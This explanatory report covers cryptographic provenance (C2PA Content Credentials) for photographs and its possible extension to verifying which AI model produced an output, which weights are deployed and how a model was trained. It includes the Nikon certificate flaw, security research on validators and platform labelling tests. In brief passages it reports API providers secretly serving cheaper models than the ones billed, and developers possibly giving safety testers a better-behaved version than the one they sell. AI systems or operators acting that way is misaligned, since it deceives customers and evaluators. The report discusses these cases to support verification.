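# Can cryptographic provenance for media be extended to AI model identity and training?

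## What a provenance signature proves, and three questions about AI models

Cryptographic provenance attaches to a digital file a signed record of where the file came from and what people or programs have done to it since. So far it is used mainly for photographs, video and audio. Cameras, editing programs and AI image generators write these records, known publicly as Content Credentials, to an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Engineers have begun to apply the same tools to the files that make up an AI model, the servers that run it and the training that produced it. How far the tools can be extended to models depends on what they do for a photograph, which people often misjudge. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), reports general confusion about the purpose and limits of these methods.

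Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. It united two older efforts, the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, through which Microsoft and the BBC worked to counter disinformation in news (C2PA, 2021). The first full specification followed in January 2022, and Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support it in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The standard is now at version 2.4. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the coalition's conformance programme, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

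### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture with a C2PA camera, a newspaper crops it, and a reader wants to know where it came from.

The camera first computes a hash of the image, a short fingerprint of its exact bytes. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, permits three hash functions. One of them, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash for an image of any size. If any byte changes, the hash changes too, and C2PA considers it practically impossible for a different file to have the same hash, whether by accident or by design. A statement about the hash is therefore in effect a statement about one particular file.

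Next the camera builds a manifest, the list of statements that will travel inside the JPEG. C2PA's word for each statement is "assertion", and C2PA (2025) makes two of them compulsory: a list of actions (here simply "created") and the image hash, which ties the manifest to the picture. Others may give the camera model or a thumbnail. A further structure, the claim, lists the hashes of all the assertions, and the camera signs the claim. In symbols, with H for the hash function and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the assertions:

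claim = (H(*a*₁), …, H(*a*ₙ)), signature = Sign(private key, claim)

One of the assertions contains the hash of the picture, so a single signature over a short list covers both the assertions and the image. The signature is a value that the camera computes with a private key, which it keeps secret. Nobody without that key can produce the value, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

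The signature alone does not show whose key it is. A certificate is a document in which an authority vouches that a key belongs to a named device, person or company. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, which a higher authority may certify in turn. The chain ends at a trust list, a set of authorities that the reader's software accepts without further proof, as a web browser does for secure websites. C2PA maintains such a list and froze an older, interim one on 1 January 2026. If a key leaks or a device misbehaves, the issuer can revoke the certificate, giving notice that nobody should trust it any longer.

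A certification authority can require a lot of evidence before it issues a certificate. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that on Google's Pixel 10 phones, a security chip generates the signing key and resists attempts to extract it. Before Google's certification authority issues a certificate, the phone must send hardware-backed evidence that it is genuine and started up in an approved version of Android, that the request comes from the real camera app, and that the chip generated the private key. Each key signs only one photograph, so nobody can link two pictures by their keys.

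Certificates expire, but a news photograph may matter for decades. The camera can therefore obtain a timestamp, a signed statement from a time-stamping authority that the manifest existed at a given time. Years later, a validator can use it to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was still valid. The Pixel 10 keeps a protected clock and can issue its own timestamps offline, as long as the phone stays switched on.

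When an editor at the newspaper crops the picture, its bytes change and the old hash no longer matches, so the editing program writes a new manifest with a new hash and signs it with its own key. C2PA's implementation guidance uses nearly this example. The new manifest lists the original photograph as an "ingredient", in the role of parent, and the old manifest normally stays in the file. A reader can follow the chain back to the camera but can't recompute the first hash from the published file, because it doesn't contain the uncropped picture. The editing program therefore checks the original when adding it as an ingredient and records the result. The reader can still verify the camera's signature on its own statements, but depends on the editing program's record to link those statements to this crop. If somebody had cropped the picture earlier in a program that doesn't support the standard,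 the history would have a gap, and the next signer would implicitly vouch for whatever happened in it.

Finally, the reader's software, called the validator, recomputes the hash, checks the signature, follows the certificate up to a trust list and checks whether it has been revoked. In C2PA's terms, "valid" means the record and the picture are intact, though the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the C2PA Trust List.

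### What the result means

A trusted result with a timestamp shows that whoever or whatever controlled a certain private key signed these statements about these bytes no later than the stated time, and that neither the statements nor the bytes have changed since. Concluding that "this camera took this picture" also requires assuming that the camera signs only what its sensor recorded, and that assumption failed with Nikon's camera certificates.

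A valid signature does not prove that the signed statements are true. C2PA says that provenance "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". A camera signs a staged scene exactly as it signs a real one. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the depicted event occurred, and that a valid history can omit the event under dispute. The signer also does not vouch for every assertion in the manifest, because the standard attributes to the signer only the assertions it created, not those it gathered.

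C2PA gives conflicting advice about files with no manifest. Its explainer warns against judging a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has Content Credentials, while its deployment guidance tells readers to treat files without them cautiously. The explainer's advice fits the facts better for now. Use of the standard is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip the record, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, so unsigned files are common and a missing manifest is not evidence of fakery. People can also make the opposite mistake. Lynch and Hanna cite research in which people who saw labels only on AI images wrongly assumed that the unlabelled ones were free of AI.

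A watermark can partly remedy stripping. It is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people cannot perceive but software can read, often even after a screenshot or re-recording. It can hold only a little data, typically an identifier that a validator can use to find the full manifest in an online store. C2PA concedes that watermarks can also be removed or forged.

### The vocabulary of models

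An AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set by training. Together with the architecture (the layout of the calculation), they determine what the model does. Weights are stored in files, and anyone can hash and sign a file. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. It produces new weights and can bypass safeguards that the original developer built in. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose weights are open to download, raises this concern.

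Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory and computation. A model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8. The smaller copy may answer much like the original, but its hash is completely different. A hash mismatch therefore doesn't show whether someone has compressed the model or replaced it with another.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can run code shielded from the machine's operator. In remote attestation, the hardware hashes the software a machine has loaded and signs the hash, so that someone elsewhere can compare it with the hash they expected. The Pixel's exchange with Google's certification authority relies on attestation. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a design for cameras, would put a TEE attestation into the manifest itself, so that a reader could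 check which firmware did the signing.

A commitment lets a company bind itself publicly to a set of weights without revealing them. The company publishes a value computed from the weights and a random number, such as a hash of the two together. Outsiders learn nothing useful from the value, and the company cannot later produce different weights that fit it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For a commitment *C*, a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the statement might be "I know weights *w* that fit *C*, and the model with weights *w* turns *x* into *y*." *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) discusses systems including ezDPS, which lets a server prove that a committed model reaches a stated accuracy on public data without disclosing the model's parameters.

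### Three questions

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into verifiable training, testing and inference, which means running a finished model. For provenance, it helps to divide the field slightly differently, by what an outsider wants to know.

**Which model produced this output?** Someone has a picture, or an answer from a paid service, and wants to know what made it. A signature would bind that output to the model's identity and, for an answer, to the prompt. The natural signer is the service that generated the output. This already happens for media. Under C2PA's guidance, which also covers models and datasets, a generator marks a new video as the product of a trained algorithm. A person who passes off a generated picture as a photograph wants this record removed. A company that sells access to models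 through an API, an interface to which customers' programs send prompts, may instead want to attribute the output to a better model than the one it used. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B but serves the 70-billion-parameter version at a higher profit margin. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that send only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model, which no single response can reveal.

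**Which weights are deployed?** The signature would bind the set of weights in a server's memory over some period to the name and version that the operator advertises, or perhaps to the version that a safety tester examined. The operator could sign, or the server's processor could, by attestation. An operator gains by lying whenever it can pass off cheap weights as expensive ones, and a developer might gain if the version it gave the testers behaved better than the one it sells. A signature on the model's files does not prove which weights are deployed, because the files on the disk may differ from the weights in memory.

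Quantisation complicates this question even when everyone is honest. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats lower precision as borderline cheating, whereas *API-TAIL* starts from the fact that honest providers do not all serve a model in the same way. Somebody has to decide how much two sets of weights can differ and still share a name, and cryptography cannot help with that decision.

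**Was the claimed training followed?** A developer may say that it kept copyrighted books or a benchmark's test questions out of the training data, stayed under a compute limit, or carried out a particular stage of safety training. A signature for such a claim has to bind the whole training process: the starting weights, data, code, sequence of updates, and final weights. The developer is usually the only party that saw the training happen, so it is the obvious signer, but it also has the most to gain from a false account.

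If a developer signs the final weights together with a description of the training, the signature ties the description to the weights, but the weights may still have come from a different training run. Edit histories in media have the same weakness because the signer chooses what to list, but a reader can at least look at the picture and judge whether the list is plausible. A reader can't look at a file of weights and see what data was used to train it. Researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs of the training computation itself, including the system Kaizen.

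### Who vouches for whom

When Google certifies a Pixel's camera, it vouches for a device that someone else is using. The photographer may have a reason to deceive, while Google usually has no stake in that particular picture. The sealed chip and the attestation are there largely to keep the phone's owner from misusing the key. Young and colleagues think such hardware is indispensable. They judge that conventional offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results and say makers should build secure enclaves into them.

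An AI company would usually vouch for itself. It trains the model, runs the servers, holds the signing key, and profits when customers and regulators believe what it says. Its signature on a statement is no better evidence that the statement is true than a press release would be. But outsiders cannot forge statements in the company's name, and the company cannot easily disown a signed statement if a leak or an audit later contradicts it.

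The contrast is not absolute. Google makes the phone and the camera app and also runs the authority that certifies them. A company whose image generator signs pictures as AI-made is also vouching for itself, but this seems mostly harmless because the company has little to gain by applying that label falsely. The arrangement is closer to the camera's when one company develops a model and another hosts it, because the developer can sign the files that the host will run. When one company does both, the outside check has to come from somewhere else. A chip maker could provide it through a processor that attests to what it has loaded. A zero-knowledge proof could also provide it by letting a verifier check the computation without trusting the company, although somebody must still establish that the commitment belongs to the model the customer was promised.

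## Nikon's camera certificates and the security of the C2PA standard

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware version 2.00 for its Z6III, making the camera the first Nikon product that could sign photographs to the C2PA standard. Owners registered with Nikon's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, applied for a certificate and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon (2025) called the scheme the Nikon Authenticity Service and aimed it mainly at media organisations and creators whose work depends on trust. The company told them they could now "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

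That was true only as long as the camera signed nothing but what its sensor had recorded. An ordinary feature of the Z6III let it sign image data it had not captured, without anyone breaking a hash function or extracting a key. A validator that checked such a file found a real Nikon signature that matched the file's bytes.

Adam Horshack, a photographer who contributes to the website Nikon Rumors, discovered the flaw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported it on 4 September, eight days after the launch. Nikon later said it had confirmed the flaw the same day. At first Horshack had only got the camera to sign a photograph from a second Z6III that had no certificate. Over the following weeks he obtained a Nikon signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the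 generated one, not a photograph of a screen.

Nikon suspended the service almost immediately. On 5 September, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced the company's notice, in which Nikon apologized and promised an update once it had corrected the problem. PetaPixel pointed out that Nikon regarded the function as a beta. That word does not appear in the launch announcement, so a news agency reading it would have had little reason to treat the service as an experiment.

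Later in September, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* called this a setback for a company that had presented the feature as a key step against misinformation. Honest early users lost out too, because the signatures on their real photographs were cryptographically as good as the one on the flying pug, so Nikon could not invalidate only the false ones.

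### Why revocation did not settle the matter

Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates but did not remove those already on cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explained that a camera went on signing until it next synchronised with Nikon's cloud, when it lost its certificate. Nikon therefore could not stop cameras that stayed offline from signing.

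Revocation is meant for this situation, but it works only if validators check for it, and most did not. PetaPixel reported that C2PA's software kit contained the code for a revocation check but that the available validation tools left it off by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his images failed validation, as they should have. He filed a request for c2patool, an open-source validator, to run the check by default.

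Nikon also switched off its online verification for all its cameras, not just the Z6III, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Other validation sites still accepted the false pictures. Horshack thought Nikon had by then done everything it could. That seems a fair judgment of the response, though Nikon was responsible for the original fault.

C2PA's specification helps explain why the tools behaved this way. A manifest can include a signed reply from the certificate's issuer confirming that the certificate was still good around the time of signing. If it doesn't, the validator can query the issuer online through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Version 2.3 requires validators to try to discover the certificate's status, but makes the online query depend on whether the validator "desires to verify" that status. C2PA gives privacy as the reason, since a query can reveal to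 an observer which picture somebody is checking. A validator that skips the query records the omission as information, not as a failure, and can still report the signature as valid.

Under another rule in the specification, a validator treats a certificate as good at the time of signing if a trusted timestamp places the signature before the revocation. This is sensible when somebody steals a key on a known date, because legitimate signatures made before the theft remain valid. The rule suits the Nikon case badly because the Z6III was defective from its first certificate onwards, so a signature from the launch week deserved no more confidence than one made after the revocation. For validators to treat timestamped pictures that way, the issuer would have to backdate the revocation to the launch.

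The practical damage was probably small, as Heise online's columnist thought, because few people used the system and the extent of the problem took weeks to become known. The columnist still considered the episode serious, since a fault in the camera undermines every later link in the chain, and proposed that members of the Content Authenticity Initiative check one another's firmware before release, even if this delayed a new camera. Competitors would have to cooperate closely, but this is one of the few proposals that address the fault itself, whereas revocation can only limit the consequences after somebody has found a fault.

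Nikon promised to announce when the service resumed, but it seems not to have done so. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), an article about changes to Nikon's cloud storage, noted on 25 August 2026 that the Authenticity Service was still disabled. Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III on 14 October. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covers exposure errors, autofocus faults and renamed menu items, but does not mention provenance.

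### Testing the standard itself

The Nikon flaw was confined to one product, but the way validators handled it raised doubts about the standard. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined C2PA's specifications, its product certification programme and a selection of validators. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Neal Krawetz runs the computer-forensics firm Hacker Factor and has evaluated C2PA since 2021, and Edward Zieglar works at the US National Security Agency.

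By the researchers' reading, C2PA's specifications make only two security claims:

- **Claim integrity:** a conforming validator can detect tampering with the credentials.
- **Weak file integrity:** a conforming validator can detect changes to the file, except in parts that the signer has excluded from the hash.

They argue that any provenance system needs three more properties before people can depend on it:

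- **Timestamp agreement:** the camera or program that made the manifest and the validator that reads it agree on the timestamp.
- **Validator consistency:** conforming validators that use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
- **Strong file integrity:** a conforming validator can detect a change to any bit of the file, including descriptive data outside the manifest.

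Golaszewski and Krawetz described the four parts of the work in a talk in February 2026. The team reviewed the text of version 2.2, ran revealing examples through several public validators, and tested the signing system in Google's Pixel 10 phone. It also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers describe a protocol's messages mathematically and assume an adversary who can intercept, alter and replay them. Software then searches for the outcomes that the protocol's rules allow. Using these models, the team found that the signing device and the validator agree on the assertions in a manifest but not necessarily on its timestamp.

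In February, Golaszewski and Krawetz said that C2PA "achieves its limited goal that assertions of provenance are tamper-evident", but in a summary dated 23 April, they and their co-authors concluded that it achieves none of the five goals. The two statements are compatible if the answer depends on who holds the signing key. While the key stays secret, an outsider cannot rewrite the assertions unnoticed. Once the key is compromised and validators ignore its revocation, whoever has it can sign anything, and the five guarantees mean little. The conclusion that C2PA achieves none of the goals therefore depends largely on the failure of revocation.

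### Revoked certificates, replaceable timestamps and unprotected data

To test how validators handle revocation, the researchers used Horshack's own signed AI image. Months after Nikon had revoked the camera's certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another conforming validator, Verifieddit, correctly reported it as invalid, but neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked, so Verifieddit users would not learn the reason.

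The C2PA specification permits revocation checks only through OCSP, in which a validator sends a query about one particular certificate, and forbids certificate revocation lists. Golaszewski and colleagues think this gets the privacy argument backwards, and they are right that lists are more private. With a list, the validator downloads the details of all revoked certificates and looks for a match on its own machine, so the issuer does not learn which picture anybody is viewing. Lists might be impractical for a design like the Pixel 10's, where each key signs a single photograph, because withdrawing trust from one phone could mean listing a great many certificates. But that engineering problem is a weak reason for letting validators skip the check altogether.

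The camera signs first, and a time-stamping authority then signs a hash of the camera's signature together with the time. Because the camera's signature does not cover the timestamp, someone can replace the timestamp with another without invalidating that signature. The researchers changed the date on an example image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

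They describe this as forging or altering timestamps, which may sound worse than it is. An honest authority certifies only the current time, so a substitute timestamp from one can make a signature look newer than it is, but not older. The newer date is not strictly false, because a timestamp shows only that the signature existed by that time. But readers assume the date beside a photograph is when it was taken, and Young and colleagues warn of the harm when someone presents a past catastrophe as current. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting signed, timestamped assertions in the manifest, which they say would resist this manipulation.

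The unprotected regions come from the exclusion range, a set of positions in the file that the hash skips. C2PA supports it partly for privacy, so that a photographer can remove the location from a signed picture. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts its GPS data in such a range. The researchers changed the location in a signed Pixel photograph, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change. The hash still covered the image, but the location may be what is in dispute in a photograph from a war zone.

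This finding conflicts with C2PA's public explainer for the current version of the standard, which states that "any alteration to either the asset or the provenance, however insignificant" breaks the match between them. That is true only for bytes the hash covers, and readers can't easily tell which bytes those are. Golaszewski and colleagues propose protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to handle later removals, so that a photographer could still delete a location but nobody could substitute another without detection.

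### Validators that disagree, and pictures that expire

Two tools can give opposite answers about the same file even if neither has a bug. C2PA's specification requires a validator to be compatible with at least one version of the standard. The validator may ignore any construct from a version it does not support and process the rest of the manifest. Version 2.2 manifests did not declare which version they followed. Golaszewski and Krawetz also criticised rules that allow validators to ignore malformed fields. In their tests, tools disagreed even on whether AI had generated a picture.

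A watermark in an image's pixels can also contradict its manifest. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with images whose valid manifests asserted human authorship while their watermarks contradicted that claim. Each check passed on its own because neither takes the other's result into account. A validator that reads only the manifest would not detect the contradiction.

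The researchers' example of expiry is a picture from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State. It validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in both Adobe's Inspect tool and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and political advertisements and some financial records have retention periods of about two years. A credential that stops verifying within a year is of little use for any of these.

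A trusted timestamp is supposed to prevent this. Without one, the validator checks whether the certificate is valid today, and eventually it won't be. Timestamps are optional, so an archive that wants its pictures to verify in ten years has to make sure they are timestamped. Changes to the trust lists also affect whether old pictures verify. When C2PA announced that it would freeze its interim list, it promised that content signed while a listed certificate was valid would always count as valid under the older trust model. The promise helps readers only if validators keep supporting that model.

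### What certification covers

C2PA runs a conformance programme for the software and devices that write credentials, for validators, and for the authorities that issue certificates. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants must sign a legal agreement, supply evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from the programme's staff. They must also complete a template on the product's security architecture, including how it generates and stores keys and guards against abuse. Successful products go on a public list.

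Golaszewski and colleagues object that nobody in this process examines the product's source code or tests how it works. They also found no defined security requirements for validators, which would explain how two certified validators could accept a revoked certificate or give different results for the same file. They reviewed version 0.1 of the programme, so later versions may be stricter. C2PA (2026) describes the programme as helping to ensure that any product displaying a Content Credentials badge "handles authenticity data accurately", but the manufacturer's own documents are weak evidence of that. The Z6III's fault lay in how an ordinary feature interacted with signing, and finding it required using the camera in a way its designers had not expected. A document about key storage would probably not have exposed it.

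### What versions 2.3 and 2.4 changed

C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, which its version history dates to December 2025. A signing program can now record which version of the specification it followed and which trust list it used to check earlier manifests in the chain. C2PA also clarified how validators should handle OCSP responses. Google improved the Pixel 10 Pro, whose original software had complied with the specification but left important descriptive data out of the signed claims.

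The larger problems remain. Declaring the version and checking revocation online are both still optional. Version 2.3 even extended exclusion ranges to another method of hashing files. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study. When it announced version 2.3 in February 2026, before the study was published, it listed "stronger security" among the improvements and said that it had updated how it validates data and detects tampering. The announcement does not address the study's specific findings.

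Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism and legal evidence. This seems right for courts and financial disclosures, at least until revocation checks are compulsory and validators agree with one another. The case is weaker for journalism, because an editor usually has other evidence besides the signature. A heise online column gives the example of a picture of the US president taken outside the White House. If a well-known agency photographer publishes it, that is already some evidence that it is authentic, and a signature adds to it. A picture from an unknown source has much less other evidence to support it, so the faults in the standard matter more.

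### Secure hardware and graded certificates

In January 2026, Young and colleagues at Microsoft ruled out high-confidence results from conventional offline cameras unless the hardware contains a secure enclave, an isolated area for sensitive code and keys. They call a result high-confidence when a validator can, under defined conditions, confirm claims about a file's origin and edits with certainty. Their conclusion carries some weight because Microsoft helped found C2PA.

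Young and colleagues argue that the security of signing depends on who controls the machine. In a data centre, the administrators of a signing service have a motive to run it properly, and several layers of security protect the keys. The owner of a personal computer can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the key, but it is much less effective at stopping an unauthorised program from using it. The resulting signature validates even though the assertions may be false. They worry that large numbers of such records would damage the reputation of the more reliable ones that cloud services produce.

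They find the problem fairly tractable on phones, because Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the system's protections and can attest that the expected signing program is running unmodified. The problem is much harder on ordinary computers, where most applications would need extensive redesign. Cameras vary, and some expensive models may already contain secure chips. The researchers do not suggest abandoning offline signing, because people photograph important events in places without reliable internet.

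This reasoning holds only if a data centre's administrators are on the side of the person checking the signature. But an AI company that signs statements about its own models, like the camera's owner, has full control of the machine and may have a reason to misuse the key.

An enclave might not have prevented Nikon's failure either. It protects the key and the program inside it, but if that program accepts image data from the wrong source, it will still sign the data. Young and colleagues write that a general system for secure signing must account for what enters the enclave, including the path by which data reaches it. A server that signs an AI model's answers has the same problem. Even if its key is safe and its hardware has no weaknesses, the software around the key could pass in text from another model.

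C2PA has responded to differences in security by grading products at two assurance levels in its conformance programme. The level indicates how much confidence one can have that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. The certificate authority SSL.com explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that Level 1 has more flexible requirements, while Level 2 requires stricter controls backed by hardware. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product based on its design, but a particular device can receive a certificate at a lower level. The certificate includes the level, which a validator can read.

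These levels represent a product's security more accurately than a single pass mark, but they have limits. C2PA listed the Pixel 10 at the highest level, yet the Pixel 10 Pro's location data could be changed without detection. The phone behaved as Google intended, and the level describes only how securely a product does its intended job, which may not include protecting the location. A level also helps only if people see it. When Young and colleagues wrote, there was no guidance on how a level should affect what a validator displays, and each platform could show the level, ignore it or hide manifests from products with low levels. They urged C2PA to make sure that certificates represent a product's actual security, and to update the lists of trusted signers after incidents.

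Some manufacturers have tried to narrow the gap between capture and signing. In September 2026 Apple published the design of a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), the mode signs the pixel data at the sensor and then develops the picture on Apple's servers, under Apple's signature. Signing this early should make it harder for other camera features to introduce data from elsewhere. But the design shifts trust from C2PA to a single company, and developers who discussed it objected that the mode's promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. They also pointed out that somebody can still photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which does use the C2PA format, partly addresses this by checking whether the camera captured a real three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a display. As of December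 2026 the service covers still photographs but not video.

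## Content Credentials on AI-generated images across social platforms

Commercial image generators avoid much of the trouble cameras have had with Content Credentials. A generator usually runs in its maker's data centre, so the customer never holds the signing key. Several large AI companies now sign the images their systems generate, and no other scheme for recording which system produced an output operates on a comparable scale. Most failures occur when someone posts the image and the platform discards or ignores the credentials.

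### What a generator's manifest contains

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes the manifest for a picture generated from a text prompt. The manifest begins with a "created" action, which must give the time, the name of the generating software (in C2PA's example, version 3.5 of the fictional "Fabrikam Text2Image") and a source type. The source type comes from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media. For a wholly synthetic picture the value is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", meaning that a trained model made it without using existing media as its main input. Other values mark a photograph that a model has enhanced, or a composite with at least one synthetic element.

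The company that runs the generator signs the manifest, and the certificate identifies the company. A reader with a suitable validator can therefore see which company signed the picture and which of its products the company says made it.

A product name does not identify a model precisely, because a company can update the weights behind a product, or send different requests to different models, and keep the name. C2PA has since added a separate assertion for AI disclosure, which Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* dates to version 2.4 of the standard in April. It has fields for the model's type, name and identifier, and for how closely a person supervised the work. C2PA describes this as "full disclosure of the AI model(s) used", but only the type is compulsory. One example in the guidance gives the type as "diffusion", a family of image-generating methods that many unrelated models use.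 Another gives a label for models that use a popular software library. The identifier in both examples is a web address. None of these fields has to contain a hash of the weights, although C2PA has a separate way to link an output to a signed record of the model.

The manifest can also include what C2PA calls the generation recipe: the prompt, any reference images, and settings such as the random seed and the number of processing steps. An auditor with the same weights and software could in principle run the recipe again and compare the images, which would be much better evidence about the model than a name. But companies that sell access to a generator rarely release its weights. Prompts may also contain personal information, so C2PA tells developers to get the author's consent before embedding them.

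When a picture is edited, the editing program becomes a second signer. If someone uses a generative tool to remove a tree from a photograph, the program can record the rectangle it altered, and a viewer's software can then highlight that area. If the program uses an outside generator that returns no manifest, it may declare the generated element synthetic itself, and the viewer then has to rely on the program's claim about where the element came from.

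### Adoption by late 2026

OpenAI says it began adding credentials in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced a wider set of measures. CalcSnippets' *Content Provenance Has Stopped Being a Policy Side Quest* lists them as Content Credentials, C2PA conformance, Google's SynthID watermark and an early public verification tool. Google's Gemini also writes C2PA manifests. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 it did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from meta.ai.

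Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offers a browser tool that checks supported files for a Claude credential. *A provenance checker is useful* (claudenews, 2026) points out that the tool identifies only the credential and does not establish whether Claude helped make the file. Many users will probably miss the difference. A file that has lost its credential gets the same result as one that Claude had no part in making.

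Some phones and cameras now attach provenance data too. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits the Pixel 10 with bringing provenance to millions of people, and mentions Sony's PXW-Z300, a professional video camera that writes credentials as it records. *Digital Provenance*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, says Samsung's Galaxy S25 also signs media. In October 2026 the UK's Government Communications service announced that it was trialling Content Credentials to help the public recognise genuine government material.

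The largest number comes from TikTok. When it joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total combines labels from Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own declarations, so it doesn't show how many came from Content Credentials. Nobody outside TikTok knows how many AI-generated items were posted without a label, so outsiders also can't calculate what share was labelled.

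The Content Authenticity Initiative also has more than 6,000 members, but membership is even weaker evidence of use. In 2025 the Washington Post generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video system, and uploaded it to eight platforms to see which would preserve and show its credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and its notice was hard to find. In its report, which the AI Incident Database has archived, the newspaper called the standard effectively useless if platforms don't implement it.

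Some platforms strip Content Credentials metadata when they process an upload. Goedecke reports in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* that an image lost its manifest when sent through Facebook messages. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work, told the publication Indicator that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it to users. Professional software has similar problems. Rubinlake cites a June 2026 test by AI Identifiers in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. The rest ran into file-transfer limits, moderation steps or older publishing systems that removed the metadata.

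### Indicator's two platform tests

Indicator, which investigates digital deception, has produced the most systematic figures. For *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering.* (October 2025), Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta published AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or about 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, while TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. When Indicator put the results to the companies, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute them, and Google and LinkedIn did not reply.

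Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before, though the best still failed to label a third. Shortly afterwards, IPTC explained that the pattern depends mostly on which kind of metadata each generator writes and each platform reads. The table combines Indicator's rates with IPTC's explanation.

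| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Which generators it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All content from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta AI |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta AI, but not Google |
| YouTube | About half | All content from OpenAI, none from Meta AI |
| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta AI |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some images from Meta AI |

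OpenAI and Google put the source type inside a C2PA manifest. Meta AI uses the same IPTC vocabulary but writes it into ordinary photo metadata, without a C2PA signature. LinkedIn checked only C2PA manifests, so it missed Meta's images. Instagram appeared to check only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest checked both, but its software could not read Google's more complex manifests, because Google and OpenAI follow different versions of the C2PA specification. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which presumably explains why both scored 67 per cent.

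These are fairly ordinary engineering faults, which is somewhat encouraging. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and need only the will. It would also help if Google and OpenAI followed the same version of the specification.

The tests were also easy because the testers posted files straight from known generators and made no effort to hide where they came from. The rates therefore show how platforms treat cooperative users. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't sign its output. Even an honest advertiser has a motive to prefer unlabelled pictures. Billo cites experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew much less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made.

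Indicator counted a post as correctly labelled if the platform marked it as AI-generated, so a platform could have scored perfectly without showing viewers which company's system made each image, let alone which model. The manifest may contain that information, but a general label leaves it out.

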